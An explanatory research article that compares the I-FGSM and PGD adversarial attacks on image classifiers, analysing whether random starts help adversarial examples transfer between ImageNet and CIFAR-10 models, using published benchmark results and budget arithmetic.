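# I-FGSM and PGD as transfer attacks: does randomness make adversarial examples transfer better?

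## I-FGSM, PGD and the ways an attack can be random

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern was about as strong as the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. Ordinary noise fools a model far less often, even when it is much stronger (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). The pattern works because the attacker computes it from the model.

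The same altered image often fools other models, including models with a different architecture or different training images. Researchers call this transfer, and it helps attackers who cannot see inside the model they want to fool. Computing the pattern requires gradients, which can't be calculated without the model's weights, and the owner of a commercial image service keeps those private. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways around this. The attacker can query the service repeatedly and learn from its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead works offline on a surrogate, a model for the same task that the attacker has in full, and then sends the finished image to the target. When the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is white-box.

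Fooling the surrogate is easier than fooling a different model. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked the classifier ResNet-152 with 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A one-step attack fooled ResNet-152 on 71.5% of them, and a ten-step attack on 99.9%. The same two sets of attacked images fooled a different classifier, Inception V4, 21.5% and 21.0% of the time. The extra steps made the attack much stronger on the surrogate but did not help against Inception V4, so researchers look for changes that do improve transfer, and randomness is one candidate.

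### The budget

An attacker needs a limit, since with no limit one could simply swap the panda for a gibbon. The usual limit is an L∞ budget, written ε: the most that any single pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 for each colour, so ε = 8 lets every value move up or down by at most 8, and all of them may do so at once. Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε = 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. (An L2 budget limits the overall length of the change instead, so a few pixels may move a lot.)

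Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to show why such small changes matter. The model multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds the results, so a change η to the input shifts the output by w·η. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the largest shift comes from η = ε·sign(w), which moves every input by the full ε in the direction that increases the output. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the shift is ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of them.

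### The update rules

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation to it near any given image. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label y a lower probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising that value would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value by the whole budget.

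The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from where the attacker took the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method, or BIM; most of the transfer literature says I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. It also keeps values between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise by only 5. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which makes 10 steps at ε = 8. The procedure has no randomness, so the same image and model give the same result every time.

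PGD, projected gradient descent, entered this field with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wanted a strong attack to train robust networks against. The version they trained with begins at a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

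They had also used random starts to explore the loss around an image. From 100,000 starts on the same image, the final losses were similar, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the budget. That supported their claim that PGD is about as good as any attack that uses only gradients. The claim concerns the loss of the attacked model, so it doesn't establish whether the scattered end points would fool another network equally well.

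Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8, so the pixel must stay between 92 and 108. The step size is 2, the gradient signs over three steps are plus, plus, minus, and PGD's random draw for this pixel is +5.

| Step | Gradient sign | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 100 | 105 |
| 1 | + | 102 | 107 |
| 2 | + | 104 | 108 (109 before clipping) |
| 3 | − | 102 | 106 |

The table uses the same gradient signs for both attacks to keep the arithmetic simple. On a real network the signs would soon differ, because the gradient at one pixel depends on all the others, and PGD has already moved them all. The random start affects the result only by changing these signs. If ε, α and the number of steps T are equal, the two algorithms differ only in the line that sets x₀.

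For an L∞ budget, PGD's "projection" and BIM's "clipping" are the same operation. Some descriptions, such as *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), treat them as a second difference between the attacks. Projection moves a point to the nearest allowed point, and when the allowed region is a box, clipping each value separately does exactly that. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) state this equivalence explicitly in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. In the software library documented in Kim's *Torchattacks* (2020), the PGD function has a switch called random_start. The printed example sets it to False, so anyone who copies that line runs I-FGSM under the name of PGD.

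### What papers mean by PGD

The loose naming goes back to the original papers. Mądry and colleagues give a formula with no random start. They introduce it as the multi-step version of FGSM, credit it to earlier work by Kurakin and others, and call it "essentially projected gradient descent". They mention the random start only in the surrounding text, where they describe their experiments.

Later papers adopted different parts of this. Wu and colleagues define BIM as T steps of size ε/T and PGD as the variant that allows a larger step. Their definition of PGD doesn't include a random start. In their experiments ε is 16, T is 10 and PGD's step size α is 2, while BIM's would be 1.6. Their PGD can therefore move a pixel by up to 20 and needs clipping, while their BIM can move it by at most 16. They average over five random seeds, and PGD's results on other models vary by a few tenths of a point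 between seeds. Either a random start or a new random choice of images for each seed would explain that variation.

Papers differ on whether PGD includes a random start. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (Davchev, Korres and colleagues, 2019) and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) both give the PGD rule without one, though the first cites Kurakin and others for PGD and the second cites Mądry. An older survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports that BIM and the L∞ form of PGD are equivalent. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes I-FGSM from PGD only by the start, which is a zero perturbation for I-FGSM and a random one for PGD.

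*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which added a running average of past gradients to I-FGSM, sets α = ε/T, and many transfer papers do the same. With that step size the image cannot leave the budget, so the ε-limit in Clip has no effect. Tao and colleagues define I-FGSM this way and PGD as the clipped version with a random start and an unrestricted step size, so their two methods differ in both starting point and step size. When "PGD" beats "I-FGSM" in a table, the reason may be a larger step. Testing the random start requires changing x₀ while keeping ε, α and T fixed, and the definition of Li and colleagues is the one that suits this test.

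### Four places to put the randomness

A random start changes only the line for x₀, but it can take different forms. Kim lists a one-step attack, R+FGSM, that first moves every value up or down at random by a fixed amount, then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step. He also lists a training method, TRADES, whose starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of one pixel level. This noise is so small that the attack in practice begins at the clean image.

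With random restarts, the attacker runs the whole attack R times from different starts and keeps one result, so the algorithm also needs a rule for choosing which one. Each run follows the same update rule, and the full attack takes R times as many gradients. For example, 40 steps with 20 restarts, one of the settings of Mądry and colleagues, takes 800 gradients per image. The use of this term is also inconsistent. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduces "random restarts" to mean a random start, where the first point is sampled near the image instead of being the image itself. Mądry and colleagues list "1" under restarts to mean a single run.

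Per-step randomness changes the update rule. One well-known version, diverse inputs, passes the current image through a random transformation H before taking the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(H(xₜ), y)))

With probability p, H resizes and pads the image; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The attacker draws a new H at every step. Li and colleagues also test adding uniform noise to the input and dropping random patches of the perturbation. An attacker can also add noise to the gradient just before taking its sign.

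A random start changes only where the attack begins on the loss surface, while a random transformation changes the objective the attack maximizes. Gu and colleagues write that objective as the average loss over all the transformations that might be drawn, so a perturbation that works only when every pixel is exactly in place scores badly. Each step estimates this average from one random draw. An attacker who wants a steadier estimate can take m draws per step and average their gradients, which takes m times as much computation. The scale-invariant method also averages gradients, but over a fixed set of dimmed copies of the image, so it gives the same result every time.

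The last option is to change the surrogate at random. The formula stays the same, except that the gradient at step t comes from a model fₜ that the attacker redraws, often at every step. This is similar to per-step randomness, but it randomizes the model's weights instead of the image. The attacker needs a source of models to draw from, and Li and colleagues describe two methods that provide one. LGV keeps training an existing network at a high learning rate and collects the versions it passes through. The other method fine-tunes the surrogate into a Bayesian model, which has a distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. An attack can also use several surrogates without any randomness, as when Wu and colleagues attack ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together.

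PGD as usually defined makes only the first of these changes. It draws random numbers once per run, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 colour image. For a given starting point and surrogate, the rest of the run is as deterministic as I-FGSM. A ten-step attack with diverse inputs draws random numbers at every step, even if it starts from the clean image. Some papers still call it a variant of I-FGSM, so the names are a poor guide to how random an attack is.

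### Measuring transfer

Papers report transfer as either the transfer success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, or the remaining accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly. A stronger attack gives a higher success rate and a lower remaining accuracy.

When the target classifies every clean image correctly, its accuracy on the adversarial examples and the attack's success rate add up to 100%. Li and colleagues ensure this by using 5,000 ImageNet images that all their target models classify correctly. In one of their tests, I-FGSM examples made on a ResNet-50 left the targets with an average accuracy of 87.79%, which is a success rate of 12.21%. They still report accuracy because measuring success rate properly usually requires images that every target classifies correctly, which makes it awkward to add a new target later.

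Without such a selection, subtracting accuracy from 100% overstates the attack's success. The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD examples made on a separately trained copy cut that to 64.2%. Subtraction gives a success rate of 35.8%, but the network already got 12.7% of images wrong before the attack. Assuming the attack turned no wrong answer into a right one, it flipped (87.3 − 64.2) / 87.3, or about 26%, of the images the network had classified correctly. With PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, accuracy was 86.0%, so subtraction gives a success rate of 14%, while the corrected figure is about 1.5%.

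Gu and colleagues use yet another denominator. Their fooling rate is the number of examples that fool both the surrogate and the target, divided by the number that fool the surrogate. The choice hardly matters for attacks that nearly always fool the surrogate, but it can reverse a ranking when an attack is weaker. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and VGG19 as target, Wu and colleagues report 42.0% success for FGSM and 45.0% for PGD, counting all images. FGSM fooled its surrogate on only 71.5% of them, so its fooling rate could be as high as 58.7%, while PGD's stays at about 45%.

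## A direct comparison of I-FGSM and PGD across many ImageNet models

Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM and PGD with the same budget, step size and step count on ten ImageNet classifiers, as part of a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks called TA-Bench. The two attacks did about equally well, but PGD was slightly worse in most cases.

### The TA-Bench protocol

Each of the ten classifiers serves as the surrogate in turn, with the other nine as targets, which gives 90 surrogate–target pairs. ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. MLP-Mixer-B belongs to neither family. Many earlier papers tested only ResNet and Inception models, and Li and colleagues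 report that they would have reached different conclusions had they done the same.

The test images are the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten classifiers label correctly. Every attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and takes 100 steps of 1/255. A pixel can go from its original value to that limit in 8 steps, so 100 steps is a long run.

TA-Bench also keeps each target's own image pre-processing. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop a picture before classifying it. ResNet-50, for example, resizes the picture to 256 × 256 and cuts out the central 224 × 224. The attacker doesn't know which of these operations a target uses. Many earlier papers skipped them and fed the attacked image straight into the target, which made the attacks look stronger. With the same I-FGSM examples from a ResNet-50 surrogate, the targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without pre-processing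 and 87.79% with it, probably because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and smooths out part of the adversarial pattern.

### The results

The table shows the nine targets' average accuracy on the adversarial examples from each surrogate. The last column gives the same gap between PGD and I-FGSM for a second experiment with an L2 budget (ε = 5, with 100 steps of length 1). A positive gap means PGD did worse.

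| Surrogate | I-FGSM | PGD | Gap, L∞ | Gap, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 88.36% | +0.57 | +0.31 |
| VGG-19 | 91.21% | 91.63% | +0.42 | +0.91 |
| Inception v3 | 93.71% | 93.72% | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% | 95.74% | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 88.50% | +0.18 | +0.63 |
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 90.83% | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 90.71% | +0.43 | +0.75 |
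| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 89.89% | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 94.57% | −0.24 | +0.28 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 94.37% | 94.46% | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Average | 91.58% | 91.84% | +0.26 | +0.29 |

These averages correspond to success rates of 8.42% for I-FGSM and 8.16% for PGD, a difference of 13 images out of 5,000 for a typical surrogate–target pair.

(The PGD figures come from an appendix table whose caption describes the targets as robust models. The caption is almost certainly a copying error. The table's I-FGSM row is identical to the one in the main results for ordinary targets, and the benchmark's separate test on robust targets has a much higher average, 96.25%.)

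PGD does worse than I-FGSM with nine of the ten surrogates under each budget. The exception is Swin-B under the L∞ budget and ViT-B under the L2 budget. Because neither network is the exception under both budgets, these results are only weak evidence that either is particularly suited to random starts.

Li and colleagues also tested stronger attacks with and without the random start, including attacks that use momentum or add fresh noise to the image at every step. Their appendix has 18 such pairs across both budgets, counting the two plain comparisons above. The version with the random start is worse in 16 pairs (by 0.01 to 0.51 points), tied in one and better in one. On average, then, a random start does not help an attack that already draws random numbers at each step.

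The random start helps in only one pair, momentum under the L∞ budget, where it lowers the targets' average accuracy from 87.64% to 87.38%. Most of that gain comes from one surrogate, ConvNeXt-B, with which accuracy falls from 82.99% to 80.93%. Without ConvNeXt-B, the average gain would shrink to about 0.06 points. Under the L2 budget, the random start also helps two of the momentum attacks from ConvNeXt-B, by 0.62 and 0.89 points, but other surrogates cancel that gain, and it mostly disappears when the attack also transforms the image at random. These results give a reason to try a random start only when attacking with momentum from a ConvNeXt surrogate.

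### Is a quarter of a point a real difference?

PGD does slightly worse than I-FGSM on nearly all the surrogates. The L∞ gap averages 0.26 points across the ten surrogates, with a standard error of about 0.08 if they are treated as independent repetitions of the experiment, which would normally count as a detectable effect. The ten results aren't independent, since they share the same images and mostly the same targets, but their consistency is still notable.

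The comparison calls for caution, though, because the paper gives two L2 averages for I-FGSM, 92.61% among the main L2 results and 92.31% among the comparisons of optimizers. I-FGSM has no randomness, so the two figures should agree, but accuracy is lower in the second table for all ten surrogates. The same calculation would therefore find a difference between I-FGSM and itself, slightly larger than the one between I-FGSM and PGD. Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Since it always goes in one direction, a small change in the setup seems more likely than chance. PGD's L2 average is 92.60%, which is nearly identical to I-FGSM's in the first table but 0.29 points worse than its average in the second.

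Attacks that do use randomness vary more. The benchmark's strongest combination also appears in both L2 tables, with averages of 55.46% and 55.61%. With ViT-B as the surrogate, however, the two figures are 43.36% and 44.74%, 1.38 points apart for nominally the same attack. The benchmark has no error bars, so these accidental repeats are the best available indication of its noise. The gap in question is also about as large as the variation between seeds in the PGD results of Wu and colleagues.

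The result might not hold for another copy of the same surrogate. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random seeds end up with different weights, and one may be a better surrogate than the other. Li and colleagues couldn't measure this because they downloaded a single trained copy of each model. The nearest substitute is to compare ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, three surrogates that share an architecture but had different training procedures. I-FGSM examples from these three left the targets with 90.28%, 90.28% and 89.56% accuracy. The 0.72-point spread is nearly three times the average gap between I-FGSM and PGD, and it grows to 3.84 points with the strongest combination.

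These spreads probably overstate the effect of seeds, because a different training procedure changes a network more than a different seed does. The three averages also cover slightly different targets, since no surrogate attacks itself. Seed variation partly cancels when both attacks use the same surrogate, since a poor surrogate weakens both. A useful next test would be to train several copies of one architecture and check whether PGD loses on each. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion from TA-Bench is that the random start doesn't help plain I-FGSM under this protocol. It may do slight harm, but that is much less certain.

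### A benchmark where PGD wins

PGD does clearly better than I-FGSM in a different benchmark with much smaller images. BlackboxBench's *leaderboard cifar10* reports success rates, rather than remaining accuracies, for both attacks against nine classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. PGD averages 47.1% and I-FGSM 42.9%, and PGD has the higher rate on all nine.

Both attacks have rates above 98% on one of the nine models, a VGG-19, which was very probably the surrogate. Without it, PGD averages 40.6% and I-FGSM 36.0%. PGD's largest leads are 6.5 points, against ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29. Against the one adversarially trained target, the attacks are nearly equal, at 4.4% and 4.3%. Over all nine models, PGD also has a higher average than I-FGSM with momentum, which averages 45.6%. In TA-Bench, by contrast, momentum improved I-FGSM by about 4 points and the random start didn't help.

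The choice of images can't explain gaps of this size. Zheng and colleagues, who built BlackboxBench, calculate that changing the test images gives the success rate a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points with 1,000 images. The same formula gives 0.5 points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They also redrew their ImageNet test set five times, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They used downloaded models, so this test doesn't measure the effect of training the surrogate with a different seed.

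A more serious problem is that the attacks may have run for different numbers of steps. Zheng and colleagues use the parameters recommended in each attack's original paper, when it recommends any, and describe the number of iterations as specific to the method. In their ImageNet experiments, all untargeted L∞ attacks share a budget of 0.03 (about 7.65/255) and a step size of 1/255, but not necessarily a step count. If the same policy applied to CIFAR-10, PGD and I-FGSM may have differed there in step count as well as starting point. Any gap between them on the leaderboard could then be partly due to step count, which can by itself change how well an attack transfers.

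It is also possible that the random start really is more useful on CIFAR-10, where the images are 32 × 32 pixels and the networks are different. TA-Bench doesn't cover that case. Running both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 surrogate with the same step count would settle the question and take little compute. Without that comparison, the leaderboard is the clearest result in PGD's favour among these benchmarks, but it can't be confidently attributed to the random start.

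### Both attacks transfer poorly

In a recent review and benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that I-FGSM fools the surrogate nearly every time, but target models still classify 91.58% of the attacked images correctly on average.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) generated adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 10 steps of 1.6/255. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. Its success rate against seven other ordinary classifiers averaged 19.6%, ranging from 36.5% on VGG-16 to 7.5% on a vision transformer. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images but averaged 28.5% on the same seven classifiers.

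That budget is twice the one in TA-Bench's main experiment, so a higher success rate is expected. When Li and colleagues doubled their own budget to 16/255, the targets had 76.99% accuracy on I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50, a success rate of about 23%. Although the two benchmarks use different targets and very different step counts, plain I-FGSM fails on roughly four images out of five at this budget in both. At 8/255, it does no better on newer or larger targets. Average accuracy was 93.36% on 15 further classifiers that Li and colleagues added.

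The gap between I-FGSM and PGD is also small next to the effect of other choices in the same benchmark:

| Change in TA-Bench (L∞ budget) | Targets' accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Start I-FGSM from a random point | 91.58% | 91.84% |
| Skip the targets' pre-processing (ResNet-50 surrogate) | 87.79% | 86.16% |
| Add momentum | 91.58% | 87.64% |
| Replace EfficientNetV2-M with ResNet-50 as the surrogate | 95.46% | 87.79% |
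| Double the budget to 16/255 | 91.58% | 83.71% |
| Use the strongest combination of input changes and momentum | 91.58% | 42.42% |

An attacker gains more than seven points by choosing a better surrogate, compared with about a quarter of a point by choosing the better of the two plain attacks. The strongest combination lowers the targets' accuracy by 49 points. It starts from the clean image, as I-FGSM does, but four of its five components draw new random numbers at every step.

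## What a random starting point costs when the steps are few

I-FGSM and PGD nearly tie in Li and colleagues' 100-step runs. That many steps can move a pixel across the whole budget several times, so its starting value matters little. A one-step attack can't do that. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) put a random step before a single gradient step, and the examples transferred worse in all 20 surrogate–target pairs they tried.

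### Why they added a random step

Tramèr and colleagues wanted a better white-box attack on networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. To save compute, developers of large ImageNet models had made those examples with one gradient step. A network can do well on such examples either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface close to each image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction, which is called gradient masking.

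An Inception v3 that had gone through this training showed signs of masking. On this network, a one-step attack reached 7% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached, compared with about 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface around the images wasn't flat, but the gradients were a poor guide to where the loss was high.

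The remedy was to move a short distance in a random direction before taking the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), with each entry of z drawn from a normal distribution

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y_LL))

The label y_LL is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The attack lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the formula has a minus sign. It is called Step-LL without the random step and R+Step-LL with it. Adding the random step to FGSM gives the R+FGSM attack in Kim's library. The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images, ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, so each pixel value moved 8 levels up or down at random and then 8 levels in the direction given by the gradient.

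The random step worked in the white-box case. The table gives each network's error rate when it is attacked with its own gradients, and "adv." marks adversarial training. The last column is an attack with two gradient steps and no randomness.

| Attacked network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
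| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3 (adv.) | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 (adv.) | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The most striking case is the adversarially trained Inception v3, where a random step followed by a gradient step beat two gradient steps. The gradient at the clean image was therefore worse than a random direction. The random step also helped against the three ordinary networks, which suggests that their loss surfaces are somewhat rough near the image too.

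### The same step hurts transfer

The table shows the error rates of eight of the 20 transfer pairs, along with each target's error rate on clean images.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean images | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 22.0% | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 38.0% | 35.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3 | 22.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
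| Inception v4 | Inception v3 (adv.) | 22.0% | 36.3% | 31.4% |
| Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 (adv.) | 19.8% | 30.3% | 26.3% |
| Inception v3 (adv.) | Inception v3 | 22.0% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 (adv.) | Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 31.9% | 24.6% |
| Inception v3 (adv.) | Inception-ResNet v2 (adv.) | 19.8% | 25.7% | 25.2% |

Across the 20 pairs, the random step lowers the target's error rate by an average of 4.4 points. The reduction ranges from 0.5 to 9.7 points. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on a single rate is at most about half a point, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but most are too large for that.

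The targets misclassify about a fifth of the clean images, so the raw error rates understate how much the random step weakens the attack. If we count only errors above the clean rate, the random step removes 6% to 18% of the attack's effect when both networks are ordinary. (These figures leave out Inception v4 as a target because its clean error rate isn't given.) The step removes 34% to 38% when the surrogate is ordinary and the target is adversarially trained, and 57% to 70% when the surrogate is adversarially trained and the target is ordinary.

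So transfer drops most from the surrogates where gradient masking was the problem. R+Step-LL examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled that network 64.8% of the time, but raised the ordinary Inception v3's error rate only from 22.0% to 26.7%. The random step found directions that fooled the surrogate, but those directions were mostly specific to it.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the random step "hinders transferability" but don't explain why. *LGV* (2022) cites the finding and extends it to noise drawn afresh at each step. Arithmetic about the budget explains part of the effect.

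### How much of the budget the random step wastes

Suppose the loss is linear within the budget, so that the gradient is the same everywhere. Let gᵢ be the surrogate's gradient at pixel value i, and let uᵢ be how far the attack moves that value in the direction that raises the loss. A move in the wrong direction counts as negative. The surrogate's loss then rises by

Σ |gᵢ| · uᵢ

FGSM makes uᵢ = ε for every pixel value. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 first moves each value by ε/2 in a random direction, which is the right one half of the time. The gradient step then adds ε/2 in the right direction. Half of the values end at ε/2 + ε/2 = ε and the other half at −ε/2 + ε/2 = 0, so the mean useful change is ε/2. An image has more than 100,000 values, so this mean hardly varies from one image to the next, and the loss rises by about half as much as with FGSM.

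The same factor applies to the target's loss, which rises by Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ) · uᵢ, where hᵢ is the target's gradient. The random draw is independent of both gradients, so halving the average of uᵢ also halves this sum, however similar the two networks are.

For PGD's uniform start, suppose the steps add up to exactly ε. A value that starts on the right side of the clean image, as half of them do, reaches ε and stays there. A value that starts on the wrong side ends somewhere between 0 and ε, at ε/2 on average. The mean useful change is

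½ · ε + ½ · ε/2 = 0.75ε

So PGD loses a quarter of the useful change in this case, while I-FGSM, starting from the clean image, loses nothing.

Taking longer steps, or more of them, reduces the change lost to the random start. If the steps add up to c·ε, with c between 0 and 2, the mean useful change is ε · (1 − (2 − c)²/4). This reaches ε at c = 2, because the worst start, −ε, is 2ε away from ε. The table shows the distances from the clean value for four typical pixels at ε = 8, assuming the gradient always favours raising the value.

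| Starting point | Steps add up to 8 | Steps add up to 10 | Steps add up to 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (I-FGSM) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| −2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| +2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| +6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean of the four random starts | 6 | 7 | 8 |

(Averaged over all possible starts, the middle column gives 6.875 rather than 7.)

The same problem arises in adversarial training with random starts. *Fast is better than free* (2020) trains networks with a single gradient step from a uniform random start, and notes that a step of size ε may not reach the edge of the budget. It uses a step of 1.25ε instead, which by the formula above gives an average displacement of 0.86ε.

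In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proved a closely related upper bound on the expected L2 length of the perturbation produced by a uniform random start and one clipped step of at most 2ε. The bound never exceeds the length of an FGSM perturbation, and for ε = 8 and a step of 1.25ε it is about 7 levels per pixel value. They then trained CIFAR-10 networks using FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start. Against a strong PGD attack, these networks kept 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for networks trained with the random start and 36.35% for those trained using FGSM with the full step of 8.

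*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* concludes that the random step mainly makes the perturbation smaller. This helps in training, because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. In a transfer attack with a fixed budget, a smaller perturbation is usually a disadvantage.

### What this predicts for common settings

How much a random start weakens the attack depends on how far the steps can move a pixel in total. Many transfer papers use ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε. The step rule of Kurakin and others gives a total of 1.25ε at budgets up to 16, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) follows the same rule. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2 at ε = 8, a total of 1.75ε.

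| Setting | Steps add up to | Useful change, clean start | Useful change, uniform random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of ε/10 | ε | ε | 0.75ε |
| Steps of 1, with 1.25ε steps | 1.25ε | ε | 0.86ε |
| Seven steps of 2 at ε = 8 | 1.75ε | ε | 0.98ε |
| 100 steps of 1 at ε = 8 (TA-Bench) | 12.5ε | ε | ε |

PGD should therefore transfer noticeably worse than I-FGSM with ten steps of ε/10, but about equally well under TA-Bench's protocol, where even a pixel that starts at −8 reaches +8 by step 16 of 100. An attacker who wants a random start in a ten-step attack could avoid the loss by doubling the step size to ε/5, although a larger step may affect transfer in other ways.

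The near-tie in TA-Bench fits the prediction. For shorter runs, the most useful comparison comes from Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, who made examples on Inception v3 from 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. These are the success rates against three ordinary targets:

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
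| Inception v4 | 26.7% | 20.7% | 17.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 25.0% | 18.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 24.4% | 15.3% | 13.1% |

PGD's success rate is 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points lower than I-FGSM's, a relative drop of 14% to 18%. PGD does worse, as predicted, but the paper's settings are ambiguous. The text gives 16 steps of 1.6, which add up to 1.6ε and should reduce the useful change by only 4%. The paper's algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, which should reduce it by 25%. Because success rates aren't proportional to the loss, the observed drop can't show which step size was used.

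The pattern also does not hold against three targets trained with ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' defence. PGD's success rates were 6.1%, 5.6% and 3.1%, and I-FGSM's were 3.6%, 5.8% and 2.9%. PGD's one clear lead, on the first target, amounts to 25 images, and both attacks succeed so rarely that these results are weak evidence either way.

### What the calculation leaves out

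For one-step attacks, the arithmetic correctly predicts that a random start weakens transfer, but it overestimates by how much. If errors rose in proportion to the loss, R+Step-LL would lose half of its effect on every target, but between ordinary networks it lost 6% to 18%. Many images may need only a small push to change class, so half the useful change is enough. The loss may also be curved, so that the gradient taken after the random step is better than the one at the clean image. The white-box gains support the second explanation but don't rule out the first. Transferring a plain Step-LL attack with half the step size would help distinguish them, since it makes the same useful change without the random step.

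Results from Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show that a random step before FGSM can either strengthen or weaken a white-box attack. It lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6% on their smaller ordinary network, but raised it from 51.7% to 55.9% on the same architecture trained on PGD examples. The larger networks showed the same pattern. On the smaller PGD-trained network, one FGSM step is nearly as strong as seven PGD steps (51.7% against 47.1% accuracy), which suggests that the gradient at the clean image is a good guide there. The random step then has little to fix and mostly uses up perturbation budget.

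A random step doesn't always overcome a misleading gradient, though. The smaller network trained on FGSM examples kept 90.4% accuracy against the randomized attack and 90.9% against FGSM, but seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

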